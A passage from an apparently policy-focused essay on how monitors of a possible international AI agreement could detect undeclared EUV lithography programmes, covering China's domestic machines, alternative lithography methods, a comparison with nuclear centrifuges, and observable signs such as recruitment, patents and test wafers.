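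Either figure is much smaller than the 130 or so machines that James gives for ASML. Even so, outsiders' estimates of China's output differed by more than a factor of two, whereas ASML can state its total number of EUV machines exactly.

A dozen machines could matter a great deal to a monitor, because two of them running at a third of the speed of ASML's could make 1.2 million exposures a year, more than the roughly 800,000 that the 7 nm fab needs. Accuracy matters more than speed, though, and the evidence so far suggests that the machines can't align repeated exposures accurately enough for 7 nm. Chipmakers were testing the machines on simpler chips in September 2026 and still relied on ASML for production. Low and colleagues expect Chinese machines to reach large-scale commercial use at 7 nm only in the mid-2030s.

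The machines also still contain traceable foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce's account suggests the lenses may have come from China's second-hand market. An inspector checking a registered ASML machine should therefore make sure its lenses are still inside, especially if the owner says the machine no longer works.

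### Other ways to print a chip

Several groups are working on lithography that doesn't copy ASML's. None has shown that it can make advanced processors in quantity.

| Approach | Main developer | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light from a solid-state laser hitting tin | a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics | a laboratory light source |
| EUV light from electrons in a storage ring | Tsinghua University | research, and reported funding for a test site |
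| EUV light from a free-electron laser | xLight, United States | a light source in development, meant to feed ASML's machines |
| X-ray lithography | Substrate, United States | a new tool, not yet proven in production |
| Stamping the pattern into a soft film | Canon, Japan | machines on sale, with little use so far for advanced logic |

X-ray lithography has the longest history. SemiAnalysis' *How to kill 2 monopolies with 1 tool* reports that researchers at MIT made working devices with it in 1972 and that IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. Chipmakers dropped it because ordinary lithography kept improving.

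These approaches could remove some purchases that a monitor expects to see, such as parts for ASML's type of light source. But a storage ring or free-electron laser needs a particle accelerator, which usually requires a long or ring-shaped building with heavy shielding. A satellite analyst could spot that more easily than an ordinary cleanroom, though accelerators also have many civilian uses. In 2023 Chinese social media users mistook a synchrotron, a ring-shaped research machine under construction near Beijing, for an EUV factory.

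### Compared with a home-built centrifuge

Kemp's argument that states can build simple centrifuges without foreign help is much weaker when applied to lithography machines.

| | Centrifuges for the reference plant | EUV machine for the reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Machines needed | 1,000–2,000 | 1 |
| Parts per machine | about 100 | more than 100,000 |
| Workforce | a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians | thousands of engineers in China's programme |
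| Suppliers | possibly all domestic | ASML has 5,100 for all its products |
| Development time | about two years for simple designs | 18 years from ASML's first prototype to commercial chips |
| Who has succeeded | at least 13 countries | one company |

A centrifuge plant and an EUV machine have a similar total number of parts. But the plant needs thousands of copies of about 100 parts, so a workshop that learns to make one can keep making it. An EUV machine has to combine high-powered lasers, molten tin, extremely smooth mirrors, a vacuum system, stages that move with nanometre accuracy and millions of lines of software. One weak component can stop the machine from working.

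The rest of the fab still needs supplies. Low and colleagues estimate that Chinese producers make less than 1% of the photoresist used with DUV machines, and say that work on EUV photoresist has barely begun. A state with its own EUV machine might therefore still have to import photoresist every few months.

Far more states could evade controls by building their own centrifuges than by building their own lithography machines. Perhaps only China has enough engineers, suppliers and money to try building EUV machines soon. But China is one of the states whose compliance would matter most to an AI agreement, so a monitor can't treat it as an exception.

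### The signs that remain

A domestic programme replaces imports of complete machines with other activity that outsiders can sometimes see.

| Sign | Example from China | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Huawei recruiters approached ASML staff from at least 2020 | legal projects recruit the same people |
| Optics and laser suppliers | Huawei's investment arm backed a lens maker and a laser maker | both types of company have other customers |
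| Second-hand parts | an online auction sold older ASML equipment in October 2025 | intermediaries can obscure the buyer |
| Company records | Aishengna has no website, but its registered capital is 7 billion yuan | records don't show technical progress |
| Test wafers | SMIC tried Yuliangsheng's machine | a monitor needs a source inside the fab |
| Patents and papers | a former ASML scientist's team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months | secret work may leave none |

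The people a programme hires are probably the most useful sign. A survey of seven industry experts, cited by Low and colleagues, rated technical talent as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. Few people have built EUV mirrors or light sources, and a programme that hires several from different specialities is probably working on more than one component. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, so a monitor would have to rely on public job histories, voluntary interviews and colleagues who notice that someone has dropped out of sight.

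A secret project can also be noticed when its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. But scientists stop publishing for many reasons. If 300 Chinese researchers publish on EUV and a fifth of them stop in any two years because they retire or change jobs, 60 will stop without any secret project. A dozen more who stopped because they were recruited to one would be hard to notice unless they came from the same few laboratories. In Shenzhen's case this clue might not have appeared, because at least one institute that reportedly contributed to the prototype was still advertising for lithography researchers in March 2025, with "uncapped" salaries.

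Test wafers are the best evidence of how mature a machine is. Low and colleagues advise watching whether chipmakers use domestic machines on real wafers and paying little attention to announcements. Toolmakers need that experience to find faults. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, quotes a Bernstein analyst who thinks the work requires thousands of suppliers and customers to coordinate. Each chipmaker that joins the trials adds engineers who know how well the machine performs, and its orders for masks and photoresist may show that a trial has begun.

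Most of these signs are strongest while engineers are still developing the first machine. The tenth machine needs fewer foreign recruits and less second-hand equipment, and the chipmakers have already tested the design. By then a monitor may be unlikely to notice that one machine has gone to an undeclared fab.

An agreement would therefore have to cover the factories that make lithography machines as well as the fabs that use them. The 2015 nuclear deal similarly let inspectors monitor Iran's production of centrifuge rotors. At 20 machines a year, inspectors in a lithography maker's assembly hall could record each one before it left and then check that it reached a declared fab. Monitoring would have to start before production grew and continue without a break. After Iran stopped the monitoring of its rotor production in 2021, the IAEA could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran had.
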